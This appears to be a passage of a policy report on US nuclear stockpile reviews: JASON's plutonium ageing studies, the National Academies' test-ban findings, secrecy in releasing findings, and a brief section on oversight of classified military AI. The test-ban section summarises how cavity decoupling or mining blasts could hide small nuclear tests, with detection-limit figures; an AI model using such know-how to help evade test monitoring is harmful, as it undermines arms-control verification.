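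This is consistent with the 2006 finding but does not confirm its figure. The public summary gives no lifetime for any warhead. JASON expected the laboratories to have updated margins and uncertainties for each weapon system by fiscal 2030 if NNSA funded and scheduled the work properly.

New machines in Nevada are meant to supply some of the missing evidence by recording subcritical experiments. One of them, Scorpius, will take X-ray images of the imploding metal. Work on the machines is late. Scorpius will be completed in 2033, four years behind schedule, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). JASON wanted the experiments before fiscal 2030 if possible and no later than 2035. On the current schedule, the laboratories will have to produce their 2030 assessments without images from Scorpius, and JASON noted that the laboratories had already changed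 the research plan to allow for the delay.

JASON also warned about new statistical analyses of old test data. The experimenters had not designed those tests to detect ageing, and several things often changed between tests. If an older pit produced less energy, for example, the cause might have been its age, its explosive or some other difference. JASON wanted rigorous outside review before officials used such analyses for important decisions. Its concern applies equally whether a result favours new pits or keeping the old ones.

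JASON again recommended restoring pit production, but in milder terms than in 2019, saying that NNSA should establish capabilities that "may be needed" to deal with future ageing. In the public summary, JASON did not endorse a specific number of pits or a second factory.

### How each side uses the findings

Supporters of new production rely mainly on the 2019 letter. Thom Mason, then director of Los Alamos, acknowledged that ageing was not an immediate concern but argued that the laboratories could not show that pits would keep working until any particular date. He wanted to remove that uncertainty by making new pits at once. The trade publication Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2020) similarly described the letter as a call to start building immediately.

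Opponents emphasise the 2006 and 2026 findings. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), Dylan Spaulding, a scientist at the organisation, said the latest study showed that ageing posed no risk to the existing stockpile, and that the new pits were really for new warheads. This goes somewhat further than JASON, which cleared the weapons' present performance but left their future performance to further research. He is right, though, that the study did not support claims that ageing pits urgently need replacing.

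Not all opponents of pit production accept the 100-year figure. The Los Alamos Study Group (2023), which campaigns against production at Los Alamos, argued that nobody could claim to know that pits last that long, and that ageing was not the main reason for making new ones.

The two sides can accept the same science and still disagree. For example, suppose the country has 3,600 warheads whose pits all date from 1985, and a factory can replace 80 pits a year. Replacing them all takes 45 years (3,600/80), so production must start 45 years before the old pits reach their limit.

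| Assumed pit lifetime | Pits reach their limit | Latest start of production |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 2045 | 2000 |
| 85 years | 2070 | 2025 |
| 100 years | 2085 | 2040 |
| 150 years | 2135 | 2090 |

Production would already be late if pits lasted only the laboratories' minimum of 85 years, but would have until 2040 if they lasted JASON's minimum of 100. Pits may last longer than either minimum, so neither date is a true deadline. Producing pits for a smaller stockpile would also take less time, and some warheads could receive spare pits. The uncertainty is a good argument for being able to make pits, but a weaker one for making 80 a year as soon as possible.

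NNSA provisionally puts the cost of the planned factory at Savannah River at $25 billion and expects to complete it between late 2031 and mid-2035, according to *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (Liang, 2026). The laboratories' new assessments should arrive by fiscal 2030, before the factory opens but probably after NNSA has spent much of the money.

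## How did the National Academies answer secret questions about a test ban?

Two committees of the National Academies studied secret evidence on a nuclear test ban and published their conclusions in 2002 and 2012. Both thought the United States could keep its warheads safe and reliable without test explosions if it funded the necessary work. The 2012 committee judged that a state hiding a test in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to keep it below about one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT. It knew of no advantage a state could gain from such tests that would require the United States to resume its own. Sceptics doubt that anyone can verify a ban on explosions too small to detect, and they have made this argument again since President Trump called for new tests in October 2025.

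### The treaty and the Senate's refusal

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small. States may still run computer models, do fusion research and carry out subcritical experiments. An organisation in Vienna collects data from a planned network of more than 300 stations, which record ground tremors, sound waves in water and air, and traces of radioactive material. Its member states decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test and can add evidence from their own secret systems. If the treaty took effect, they could also request an inspection of a suspicious site. Any member could withdraw on six months' notice if its supreme national interests required it.

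President Clinton signed the treaty, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999 and it has never taken effect. The main technical concerns were whether the United States could maintain its warheads without testing, whether monitors would catch a hidden test, and what another state might gain from one.

### Two committees with access to secrets

In April 2000 General John Shalikashvili, the president's special adviser on the treaty, asked the Academies to examine these doubts. The National Academy of Sciences published the resulting study, *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, in 2002. The State Department sponsored the study, the Energy Department funded it, and three private foundations added money. The Academy's president appointed 11 committee members for their expertise, with some regard for balance. John Holdren of Harvard led the committee, which included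 former directors of Los Alamos, Sandia and Oak Ridge, a retired admiral and a seismologist.

The members needed clearances because every meeting except the first was classified. They had extensive access to secret reports. The laboratory directors, the two departments and the intelligence agencies answered their questions. Thirteen outside experts commented on the draft, including Drell, Foster and Townes, the three members of the 1990 Drell panel.

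The Obama administration announced that it would send the treaty back to the Senate, and the Vice President's office and the White House science office asked for an update. The National Research Council, the Academies' operating arm, published it as *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). Ellen Williams of the oil company BP chaired the nine-member committee, which included Bruce Tarter, a former director of Livermore, and Linton Brooks, a former head of NNSA. Five seismologists advised them. The committee read the intelligence agencies' joint judgement on the treaty, the secret 2010 National Intelligence Estimate, and heard from US officials and the Vienna organisation. It wrote a secret version and a public one, which appeared after a long security review. The findings are identical except for a few secret passages that the committee paraphrased in the public version.

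Both requests came from administrations that wanted the treaty, so a sceptic could reasonably ask whether the questions favoured it. Many of the members and reviewers had spent their careers building nuclear weapons, which made a one-sided answer less likely. Shalikashvili also did not ask the first committee whether the treaty was in the national interest, and the committee gave no opinion on that.

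### Keeping the warheads without explosions

The 2002 committee found that the United States could maintain its stockpile without explosive tests if it inspected the weapons strictly and kept good scientists, according to the Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*. Ten years later the National Research Council committee was more confident. The laboratories had found and resolved significant problems and had refurbished warheads without testing. They had also learned enough to consider reusing or replacing nuclear components to make warheads safer. This was a change from 1991, when Ray Kidder expected many safety improvements to need nuclear tests.

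The committee's confidence depended on continued research, vigorous inspection, wide performance margins, modern factories and skilled staff. It complained that recent inspections had not produced the data needed for future judgements about ageing. Most of the concerns people brought to the committee were really about money and staff. It warned that letting these capabilities decay for lack of funds would have the same effect as deliberately giving them up.

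Some weapons experts wanted permission for hydronuclear tests, in which a chain reaction starts but releases less energy than the high explosive around it. They thought such tests would preserve nuclear testing skills. The laboratories' leaders told the committee that they would rather spend the money on computer models and other experiments. In 1995, JASON had also seen no need for very small tests.

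The committee thought a technical need to test would be most plausible if a rival's actions led the United States to want a weapon it could not certify from its old test data. The United States could then withdraw from the treaty.

### How small an explosion the stations can detect

Seismometers are the best way to detect an underground test. An explosion mostly pushes rock outwards, while an earthquake mostly shears it sideways, so they produce different mixtures of waves. Small explosions are harder to pick out, partly because small earthquakes are common. About 21 seismic events a day exceed magnitude 4, and about 210 exceed magnitude 3.

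Analysts estimate an explosion's yield from its magnitude. For small explosions in hard rock, in regions where waves travel well, the National Research Council committee used this formula:

m = 4.45 + log₁₀ Y

Here m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. A magnitude of 3.4 gives log₁₀ Y = −1.05, or about 0.09 kilotons (90 tons). Most of Russia and all of North Korea have suitable rock. In regions that weaken the waves more, such as Iran, the constant is 4.05 instead of 4.45, and the same magnitude corresponds to about 220 tons.

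Seismologists usually define a detection limit as the smallest yield they would detect nine times in ten. A cheating state that wanted only a one-in-ten chance of being detected would have to use a device about a third as powerful. The committee estimated both limits for regional stations, which are within about 1,600 kilometres of the explosion, and for more distant ones. The table gives yields in tons of TNT.

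| Stations and region | Ordinary test, caught 90% of the time | Ordinary test, caught 10% of the time | Test in a hard-rock cavity, caught 10% of the time | Test in a salt cavity, caught 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional stations | 20 | 6 | 100–200 | 400 |
| Distant stations: Asia, Europe, North Africa, North America | 90 | 40 | 700–1,400 | 2,500 |
| Distant stations: rest of the world | 200 | 90 | 1,800–3,600 | 6,200 |

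The yields could be several times larger in geologically active regions. The limits are lower at places that seismologists watch closely. Cooperation between the United States and Norway had reduced the 90 per cent limit to between 5 and 15 tons at Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site.

Explosions are easier to detect above ground or in water. Radioactivity sensors would probably detect an atmospheric test of less than one ton in most places. Underwater microphones can detect explosions of 10 tons or less anywhere in the sea, and those of less than one ton in most of it. Inspectors would probably find evidence of any underground test above about 100 tons if monitors had located it precisely and the host country did not obstruct the inspection.

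Detecting a tremor does not prove that a nuclear explosion caused it. For a very small event, analysts would probably need to detect radioactive gas or inspect the site to be sure. The US monitoring system is better than the international one, but only the secret version of the report describes its capabilities. The published limits therefore probably understate what the US government can detect. But officials may be unable to show other countries the secret evidence when they accuse a country of cheating.

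### How a cavity hides a test

Corden recounts that scientists first described in 1959 how a state might muffle a test by exploding the device in a large underground cavity. In an ordinary test, the device sits tightly against the rock, and the blast crushes the rock and sends out strong seismic waves. In a big enough cavity, most of the energy raises the pressure of the gas inside, so the walls flex without breaking and the waves are much weaker.

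In 1966 American scientists exploded a 380-ton device in a salt cavity left by an earlier 5.3-kiloton explosion. The cavity reduced the apparent yield of this test, called Sterling, by a factor of about 70, to about 5.4 tons. By the formula above, an ordinary 380-ton test would have a magnitude of about 4.0, and the muffled one about 2.2. With the networks of 2010, distant stations in much of the world would almost certainly detect the ordinary test, but even regional stations would have only about a one-in-ten chance of detecting the muffled one.

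The National Research Council committee expected a reduction by a factor of only 20 to 40 in hard rock. The same device would then look like an explosion of roughly 10 to 19 tons, which regional stations might well detect. This estimate was uncertain because nobody had tried a nuclear explosion in a hard-rock cavity, and the evidence came from chemical explosions of about ten tons or less.

Larger tests are much harder to hide. The cavity's volume must grow in proportion to the yield, and a bigger cavity must be deeper and is more likely to collapse. In 1976 the Soviet Union exploded 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity 74 metres across, at Azgir in what is now Kazakhstan. The cavity reduced the apparent yield by a factor of only 10 to 20, which left a signal equivalent to at least 400 tons. The National Research Council committee rejected the claim by some critics of the treaty that a cavity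 could make a 70-kiloton test look like one kiloton. It replied that nobody could fully muffle an explosion of 70 kilotons, and that the network would detect one kiloton anyway.

The committee therefore warned against reading the salt-cavity figures in the table as practical limits. Both known muffled nuclear tests used cavities left by earlier nuclear explosions, and other countries know where such cavities are. A state could make a new one by pumping water through salt, but it would need a suitable site, and intelligence agencies would probably notice the work. Radioactive gas is also more likely to escape from a cavity, because the blast does not heat and deform the surrounding rock as it would in an ordinary underground test.

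The other method the committee took seriously was hiding a test among mining explosions. Mines set off their charges in a rapid sequence, which seismologists can distinguish from a single blast. The committee considered this method impractical for nuclear tests above 10 to 50 tons.

Repeated tests add to the risk of detection. A state with a 90 per cent chance of hiding one test has only a 73 per cent chance of hiding all three in a series of three (0.9³), and weapon designers have usually needed several tests to trust a new design.

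### What a cheating state could gain

A country with enough nuclear material could build a simple single-stage weapon without testing, so even a perfectly verified test ban would not prevent this. The benefit of hidden tests would depend on their yield and the country's experience.

- Below one ton, tests are essentially impossible to detect from a distance. The Soviet Union and Russia had carried out about 90 hydronuclear experiments by 1990, and more might help Russia maintain or modernise its warheads. The committee found no significant advantage that a state could gain at this level.
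- At the somewhat larger yields that a state might hide, Russia and China could partly check their computer models and modernise their arsenals. Russia might also develop new low-yield battlefield weapons. A less experienced country could develop an inefficient fission bomb that threatened its neighbours.
- A new type of strategic weapon outside Russia's or China's test experience would probably require several tests of multiple kilotons. Other countries would need tests of that size before they could trust a modern two-stage weapon. The international network and US systems would probably detect them.

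The National Research Council committee concluded that the United States could respond to the threats from hidden tests without testing its own weapons, because it already had or could produce weapons at least as capable. That is a good argument that the United States need not resume testing, but it is less reassuring to a country near the new weapon. The committee acknowledged that low-yield Russian weapons could threaten American allies, but added that Russia could almost certainly build them from old designs without testing, with or without a treaty.

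The committee was more worried about a general return to large tests, which would probably create new strategic threats from Russia, China and states that were only beginning to acquire nuclear weapons.

### What changed between 2002 and 2012

The first committee thought a state could not confidently hide an explosion larger than one or two kilotons. It assumed a complete monitoring network, although the Vienna organisation had certified only three stations by October 2000. The organisation had certified 264 by February 2011, so the second committee could rely largely on experience instead of a forecast. The network's main seismic stations were about as sensitive as the first committee had predicted.

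Most of the improvement came from using stations closer to an explosion. Nearby stations record high-frequency waves that reveal small events, but these waves are hard to interpret because they pass through complicated rock near the surface. Researchers used earthquakes and known explosions to map how the rock distorts them. In many continental areas, this made monitoring up to ten times more sensitive than with distant stations alone. Equipment for detecting radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep out of an underground test, went from one prototype to a working network. Monitors readily detected and identified North Korea's tests of 2006 and 2009.

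Understanding of cavity tests hardly changed, because nobody had carried out a new nuclear one. The lower limit on hidden tests therefore reflects better monitoring rather than much new knowledge of how well a cavity works. The committees also had similar views on what a cheating state could gain. The second committee had ten more years of evidence that the laboratories could find and repair faults in the stockpile, but it worried more about old factories and the loss of skilled staff.

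### The critics and the replies

Paul Robinson, a former director of Sandia, testified to both committees and reviewed the 2012 draft. He later criticised the treaty in the Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, where he recalled negotiating verification for earlier testing treaties. He believed the Senate had approved those treaties unanimously because both sides had agreed on strong verification and understood how it worked.

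This standard is hard to meet for a complete ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* explains that two earlier treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons. Distant seismometers could easily check that limit, but no remote method can verify that a state has carried out no hydronuclear tests. The 2012 committee accepted this and replied that tests so small would not bring much military advantage. That answer would not be enough for a senator who wants to prevent every violation rather than only the dangerous ones.

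Critics also object that the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. A former Russian atomic energy minister had described experiments with a nuclear yield below one ton as laboratory work and left them out of the official count of tests, and some feared that Russia would consider such experiments legal. In 2011 the State Department answered that all five recognised nuclear powers had understood by the end of the negotiations that the treaty banned any nuclear yield. This is fairly convincing evidence that Russia agreed to such a ban, but it does not show whether Russia complies. The National Research Council committee admitted that nobody could rule out very small tests at the Russian and Chinese sites without access to them.

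Foster's panel had warned in 2002 that the laboratories could not rely on their old test data forever. Harold Agnew served on both that panel and the Academies' first committee. His two positions are compatible because both groups said that long-term confidence depended on better inspections and research. The Academies' favourable answer therefore relied heavily on future governments to support that work.

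Foster reviewed drafts of both Academies reports. The Academies did not ask reviewers to endorse the conclusions and kept their comments confidential, so the public cannot tell which of his or Robinson's objections the committees accepted.

Other opponents thought the technical questions were too narrow. *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (National Institute Press, 2011) assesses the treaty's benefits, costs and risks, a judgment the Academies left to politicians. A senator could accept all the Academies' technical findings and still vote against the treaty, for example because they expected the United States to obey it more strictly than its rivals.

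### The testing debate since October 2025

Trump announced that he had told the "Department of War", his administration's name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Energy Department, not the Defense Department, tests the warheads. People disagreed about whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile flights, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle which he meant.

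Experts interviewed by Losey (2025) warned that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge. The 2012 committee had made much the same argument about a return to large tests.

In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, confirmed that the United States would return to nuclear testing on an equal basis but ruled out huge atmospheric explosions like those of the 1950s, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US to Return to Nuclear Tests on Equal Basis, Without Atmospheric Explosions* (2026). Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026) reports that his State Department colleague Thomas DiNanno told the Senate in March that nobody had discussed atmospheric tests.

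Russia and China both deny the administration's claim that they are testing in secret. Yeaw said data recorded in Kazakhstan in June 2020 pointed to a small underground nuclear explosion in China, and rejected an earthquake or a mining blast as the cause. *ZDA načrtujejo obnovitev jedrskih poskusov* (2026), a Slovenian article based on an AFP dispatch, reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found no convincing evidence of a nuclear explosion or of unusual activity at the Chinese test site. The article also reports that Robert Floyd, head of the Vienna organisation, said the organisation had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test, though he added a caveat about the size of explosion its monitors can detect.

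The Academies' committees had considered this kind of case, in which a possible test is so small that seismic data alone may not settle the question. The Nevada blast of 30 September 2026 imitated the kind of muffled test that American officials accuse China of conducting, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026). *США провели учения по поиску слабых ядерных взрывов* (2026), from the Russian newspaper MK, reports that the team set off chemical explosives and radioactive tracers in a tunnel and recorded the results with seismometers, infrasound sensors and gas samplers. In 2012 the Academies' committee had recommended experiments on muffled explosions in different kinds of rock.

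JASON's 2026 study of plutonium supports the Academies' answer about the stockpile. The published detection limits are for the networks of 2010 and are probably too high now, because the committee expected sensitivity to improve up to threefold. The committee's judgement about China most needs review. In 2012 China seemed to have no experience of hydronuclear testing, and the committee could not say how China might use such tests. If China has tested in secret since then, the committee may have underestimated what China could gain. But even proof of Chinese tests would not by itself show that the United States needs to test, because the committee's main reason for restraint was the strength of America's existing weapons and test data.

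## How did secret reviews produce public findings, and when were the findings withheld?

Reviewers of secret nuclear work have usually published their conclusions without the weapon data behind them. The Drell panel put its judgements on particular weapons in a secret section, the National Academies wrote secret and public versions of their 2012 report on a test ban, and JASON wrote short unclassified summaries. In July 2026 NNSA blacked out the whole text of one such summary, on plutonium ageing, citing a legal exemption that protects internal advice, not weapon secrets. It released the full text about three weeks later, after two campaign groups asked for it.

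### The public and secret parts of the Drell report

The House Armed Services Committee panel divided its work into three questions. It answered publicly how the government could strengthen its safety process and whether the government was applying the right safety criteria. It answered the third question, whether existing and planned weapons met those criteria, in Section V, which the committee issued separately as Secret Restricted Data. The public therefore received a full set of recommendations but not the panel's full assessment of the stockpile.

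The public part was still unusually detailed. It reproduced the 1968 safety standards word for word, gave figures comparing the explosives and propellants, and stated what shares of the stockpile had the modern arming system and insensitive explosive. It also included the letter that set the panel's task and a schedule of its official briefings, so readers could see who had requested the review and who had supplied the evidence.

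A secret appendix contained excerpts from earlier safety reviews, including the specific concerns of William Clark's 1985 task group. It also reproduced a letter setting out the Defense Department's original policy, apparently on how to balance new weapons against improvements to old ones. The panel publicly described the policy's effects, but readers could not see how officials had first justified it. The letter may also have contained weapon data, so its placement in the appendix does not prove that anyone was hiding the policy.

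Much about individual warheads was clearly not secret. Within eight months Ray Kidder had published a grade for every warhead type, based on which safety features it had. Section V therefore probably contained more sensitive information, such as how a particular warhead would respond to a fire or an impact.

### What the public could learn about the SRAM-A and the W88

The panel named both weapons in public and explained why they worried it.

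| | SRAM-A missile and W69 warhead | Trident II missile and W88 warhead |
|---|---|---|
| Main weakness | No modern arming system | Conventional explosive beside a rocket motor that can detonate |
| Accident described | A fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft hitting a loaded bomber | The motor detonates while crews are handling or loading the missile |
| Possible result | Scattered plutonium or a nuclear detonation | Scattered plutonium or a nuclear yield |
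| Public verdict | Fails the 1968 criteria | Undecided until there is better data |
| Missing from the public text | The odds of either result, and how the warhead behaves in a fire | The odds of either result, and the panel's further analysis of the accident |

A reader could conclude that the SRAM-A should not be on alert bombers, because it failed a known standard for a stated reason. The panel added that other old weapons failed the same standard. It mentioned older bombs without naming the models and did not say which warheads the new three-dimensional calculations had shown to be more dangerous. Someone living near a base could learn that the risk had risen for some warheads, but not whether those warheads were nearby.

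The W88 was harder for outsiders to judge. Readers could follow the accident step by step and see how little range the missile would lose with a safer propellant, but for further analysis the panel referred them to "the next section", which was secret. But the panel also said publicly that nobody yet had the data for a credible safety analysis of some weapons. Without this admission, readers might have assumed that the secret pages contained a reassuring number.

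### Security review at the National Academies

Officials did a security review of the National Academies' 2012 report on the test ban before its release. The report's count of monitoring stations dates from February 2011, at least ten months before publication. Peer review and editing probably took up part of that time, so the gap is only a rough guide to how long the security review lasted.

The committee said it had paraphrased only a few secret passages of its findings for the public. The public version also left out what the United States' own monitoring system can detect. This omission makes tests look easier to hide than they are, so a reader who knows about it can allow for it.

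The committee's statement is useful because it comes from the people who wrote both versions. But readers without a clearance can't compare the texts, so they have to trust the committee. The statement also doesn't show what changes, if any, the security reviewers asked for.

### JASON's unclassified summaries

JASON has published less than the Academies, and the amount of detail varies greatly. Los Alamos Study Group's *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports and Plutonium Pit Aging Documents* lists full public reports alongside studies released only as executive summaries, including a 2009 study on extending warhead lives and a 2015 study on the changing stockpile.

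The three plutonium studies also reached the public at different speeds. The Los Alamos Study Group dates the 2006 study to 28 November, and NNSA announced the result the next day. JASON signed off on its next review, a short letter, on 23 November 2019. The Federation of American Scientists was discussing the text by mid-January, almost three months before NNSA formally sent it to the Senate. The 2026 summary took 135 days to reach the public.

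The 2006 study gave outsiders the most usable information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* used it to explain how radioactive decay damages plutonium and why the result weakened the case for a replacement warhead. The 2019 letter gave outsiders much less. JASON marked it for unlimited public release but put its formal findings and recommendation in an appendix classified as Secret Restricted Data. The public could read JASON's call for new pit production but could not check how closely it matched the recommendation in the appendix.

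### The 2026 plutonium summary

Congress commissioned the third study in the spending act for fiscal 2024. JASON produced a secret report and an unclassified executive summary. The summary has about two pages of text and a cover dated 25 March 2026. Although the summary was unclassified, a notice on the cover, dated 29 January, limited distribution to NNSA and its contractors, with "Critical Technology" as the stated reason. Anyone else had to ask NNSA for a copy.

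NNSA was meanwhile taking public comments on the environmental effects of its plans to make pits, which it justified partly by plutonium ageing. NNSA wrote in the draft environmental study, quoted in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026), that many ageing pits would need replacing "in the coming years". It also rejected relying only on its 15,000 or more existing pits, partly because those were ageing too. JASON's findings were directly relevant to both claims.

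On 6 July lawyers for groups suing NNSA over the environmental study asked it to release several documents, including the JASON summary. They wrote that members of Congress had already asked for the summary without success, and that NNSA had probably held it since the end of 2025. NNSA did not respond to the lawyers' request, according to Savannah River Site Watch's *FOIA Document from NNSA* (2026). (FOIA is the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and Savannah River Site Watch is a South Carolina group that opposes the planned pit factory there.)

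The Union of Concerned Scientists had also filed a request under the act. On 15 July, the day before the public comment period closed, it published NNSA's reply, a copy of the summary with both pages of text blacked out. In the group's *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026), Dylan Spaulding asked whether NNSA was suppressing science that conflicted with its programme.

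NNSA released the readable text on 7 August to the Union of Concerned Scientists and Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which had made a similar request. Only the contact details remained blacked out, to protect privacy, but the full report is still secret. NNSA does not appear to have explained publicly why it changed its mind. Tom Clements, director of Savannah River Site Watch, credited the requests and a threatened lawsuit. On 13 August he filed a late comment based on the summary and asked NNSA to accept others like it (Clements 2026, *SRS Watch Files PEIS Comment on JASON Report Showing Plutonium Pit Aging*).

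The part of the report that NNSA released had never been classified. The headline of Fretwell (2026), *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans*, may have led some newspaper readers to think that NNSA had declassified something.

### The legal ground for the redaction

NNSA marked both blacked-out pages with the code for exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers material that an agency could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. The Department of Energy's appeals office says the exemption includes confidential dealings with lawyers, lawyers' preparatory work, and the "deliberative process", meaning the advice and internal discussion that lead to a decision. A scientific summary fits only the last category, so NNSA was presumably claiming that JASON's findings were internal advice.

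There is a reasonable case for such a rule. Advisers may be less candid if they expect their advice to be published, and the public may mistake a rejected argument for the government's real reason. The appeals office of the Department of Energy (2014) accepted that releasing NNSA's internal assessments of plutonium policy would inhibit frank discussion. JASON's 2026 recommendations also concerned decisions that were still open, such as the next five years of research and the schedule for a new X-ray machine.

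The case for withholding the findings was much weaker. Officials have sometimes argued that they cannot separate facts from opinions. The Department of Energy (2018), for example, withheld an entire document about nuclear policy because it said the two were inextricably mixed, and the requester appealed. But JASON had already listed its findings and recommendations under separate headings, so NNSA could have published the finding that plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and blacked out the advice below it.

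Congress had also ordered the study, and JASON had written the summary to be unclassified, so NNSA had little basis for treating it like a private memo between officials. Under the Justice Department's 2022 guidelines, agencies should confirm that they have considered whether a release would cause foreseeable harm. NRC, the civilian nuclear regulator, includes that confirmation on its standard form. NNSA released the same pages just over three weeks later, which suggests that it did not expect much harm.

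This does not establish NNSA's motive. The text would have been awkward for officials who cited ageing as a reason for the programme's urgency, but JASON also recommended the ability to make pits, which NNSA could have quoted in its favour. Officials may have withheld the summary out of caution or habit. Whatever the motive, withholding it kept the public from using the findings while NNSA was formally asking for comments.

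### Protecting designs and protecting policy

Secrecy about a warhead's design can be justified if the text would help someone build, copy or defeat a weapon. The secret JASON report may well contain such details, since margins differ between warheads and could reveal how each one works. The summary has no warhead names, dimensions, margins or lifetimes. It does mention research methods and planned equipment, which might explain the "Critical Technology" notice. But NNSA left the notice in place when it released the text and did not cite it as the reason for the redaction.

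The government's handling of an earlier plutonium document is harder to classify. In July 2021 Clements asked for the ten-year research plan on ageing that Congress had required. NNSA sent its final reply on 4 April 2024, almost 33 months later (NNSA 2024). About 40 per cent of the plan was blacked out, according to *NNSA Delays Urgent Research on Plutonium Pit Aging*, a statement by Tri-Valley CAREs, a group near the Livermore laboratory. The redactions included the references and the list of acronyms. A few references or acronyms could conceivably reveal a secret project, but it is hard to see why all of them would. Scott Yundt, the group's director, also objected that NNSA had relied on the exemption for trade secrets and commercial information, apparently for the same plan. Congress had asked for the plan to help it judge a public programme, so a commercial exemption seems a poor fit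 for most of it.

Another argument for withholding findings is that harmless facts can become dangerous when combined. On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon took 25 years of unclassified annual reports on weapons tests off its public website. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's explanation that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The risk is real even when no single page contains a secret. But the reports had been public for years, so foreign governments presumably have copies, and the removal mostly affects citizens who didn't save them. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that hiding reports of malfunctions could cost service members their lives.

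The bulk argument also has no obvious limit, because almost any fact about a weapon could be useful in combination with others. Officials can apply it to an embarrassing test result as easily as to a technical weakness. To tell which they are withholding, an outside reviewer would have to see the combined information that officials fear releasing, which again requires a clearance.

### How a public summary can mislead

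A short summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. The 2019 letter is the clearest example. JASON urged NNSA to restore pit production quickly, but Stephen Young of the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that the public letter contained no supporting data. Liang writes that the letter partly served to justify NNSA's current plans. Those plans date from 2018, so the letter can only have strengthened a decision the government had already made. Officials could cite JASON's authority for that decision even though critics could not examine its reasons.

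Readers who can't see the evidence tend to study the wording instead. Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland noticed that JASON wanted more research into how soon ageing might seriously weaken a warhead, and inferred that scientists did not yet know. His inference was sound, since the 2006 study had given only minimum lifetimes. But this method can mislead, because a phrase may reflect an editor's taste or a security reviewer's request.

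The 2026 summary was open to the same kind of reading. Savannah River Site Watch was right that JASON's advice on pit production had become milder since 2019, but it went too far in saying that JASON had not made pit production a priority. In the sentence the group relied on, JASON wrote that NNSA "must prioritize" certain experiments "along with establishing pit production capabilities". The most natural reading is that both are priorities.

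Other critics also simplified the findings. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists introduced *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) by saying that NNSA was fixing a problem that "elite scientists say doesn't exist", although JASON had observed gradual changes. Spaulding and Asplund were more careful in the article itself, writing that ageing did not call present performance into question. The public summary doesn't support NNSA's statement that many pits would need replacing in the coming years either, as it contains no replacement dates. Readers could catch both sides' exaggerations because the text had been released.

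### What checks exist

The simplest check is for reviewers to describe what they left out. The Drell panel listed its secret section and appendix in the table of contents and explained what the section covered. The Academies' committee explained how its two versions differed. JASON's 2026 summary lists the kinds of evidence JASON used, but it does not explain how the full report differs from the summary or indicate whether the full report contains lifetimes for particular warheads.

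A better check is for a second cleared reader to examine the same evidence. Kidder did this in 1991, when he reviewed the Drell panel's work at the request of members of Congress. GAO did something similar for the plutonium research plan, publishing an account of it on 29 February 2024, five weeks before NNSA sent Clements his redacted copy. Kidder and GAO could report independently on what they had seen, so neither had to persuade the public to trust the original reviewers.

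Congress can also compare a summary with the secret report, but only if the agency provides both. NNSA's 2020 package to the Senate included the JASON letter, separate responses from Los Alamos and Livermore, and a report by NNSA's own advisory committee, which NNSA said did not necessarily reflect its opinions. Senators and their staff could look for disagreements among these documents. In 2026, if the lawyers' letter is right, members of Congress could not at first get even the unclassified summary.

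People without clearances have to use the Freedom of Information Act. If refused, they appeal first to an office of the Energy Department, NNSA's parent department, and can then go to court. In July 2026 Nuclear Watch New Mexico sued for a different document, an internal review of the pit programme. The deputy energy secretary, James Danly, had ordered the review in August 2025 with a deadline of 9 December, and Congress had told NNSA to hand over a copy.

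## Who evaluates classified military AI now?

The Defense Department mostly evaluates its own classified AI. As of late November 2026, there is no public evidence that an outside body has tested a commercial AI model in the form the US military uses on its secret networks. Congress has ordered a standard assessment of the department's main AI systems, but it set a deadline of January 2028 and put the office that promotes military AI in charge. Reviewers with more independence have studied commercial models or the department's management, but apparently not the classified systems.

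### The models on classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks, and added an eighth a few hours later. The eight are Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that Nvidia backs. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), the approval covers networks that hold secret data and the more restricted ones above them. The Pentagon did not say when each company's AI would be available, so the list does not show which companies' models are in use.

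The best-documented use is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. The military uses it for command and control, following events on the battlefield and combining intelligence (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). Maven previously included Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic wanted its contract to restrict use of the model for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the department insisted on using it for all lawful purposes. The department then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the dispute went to court.

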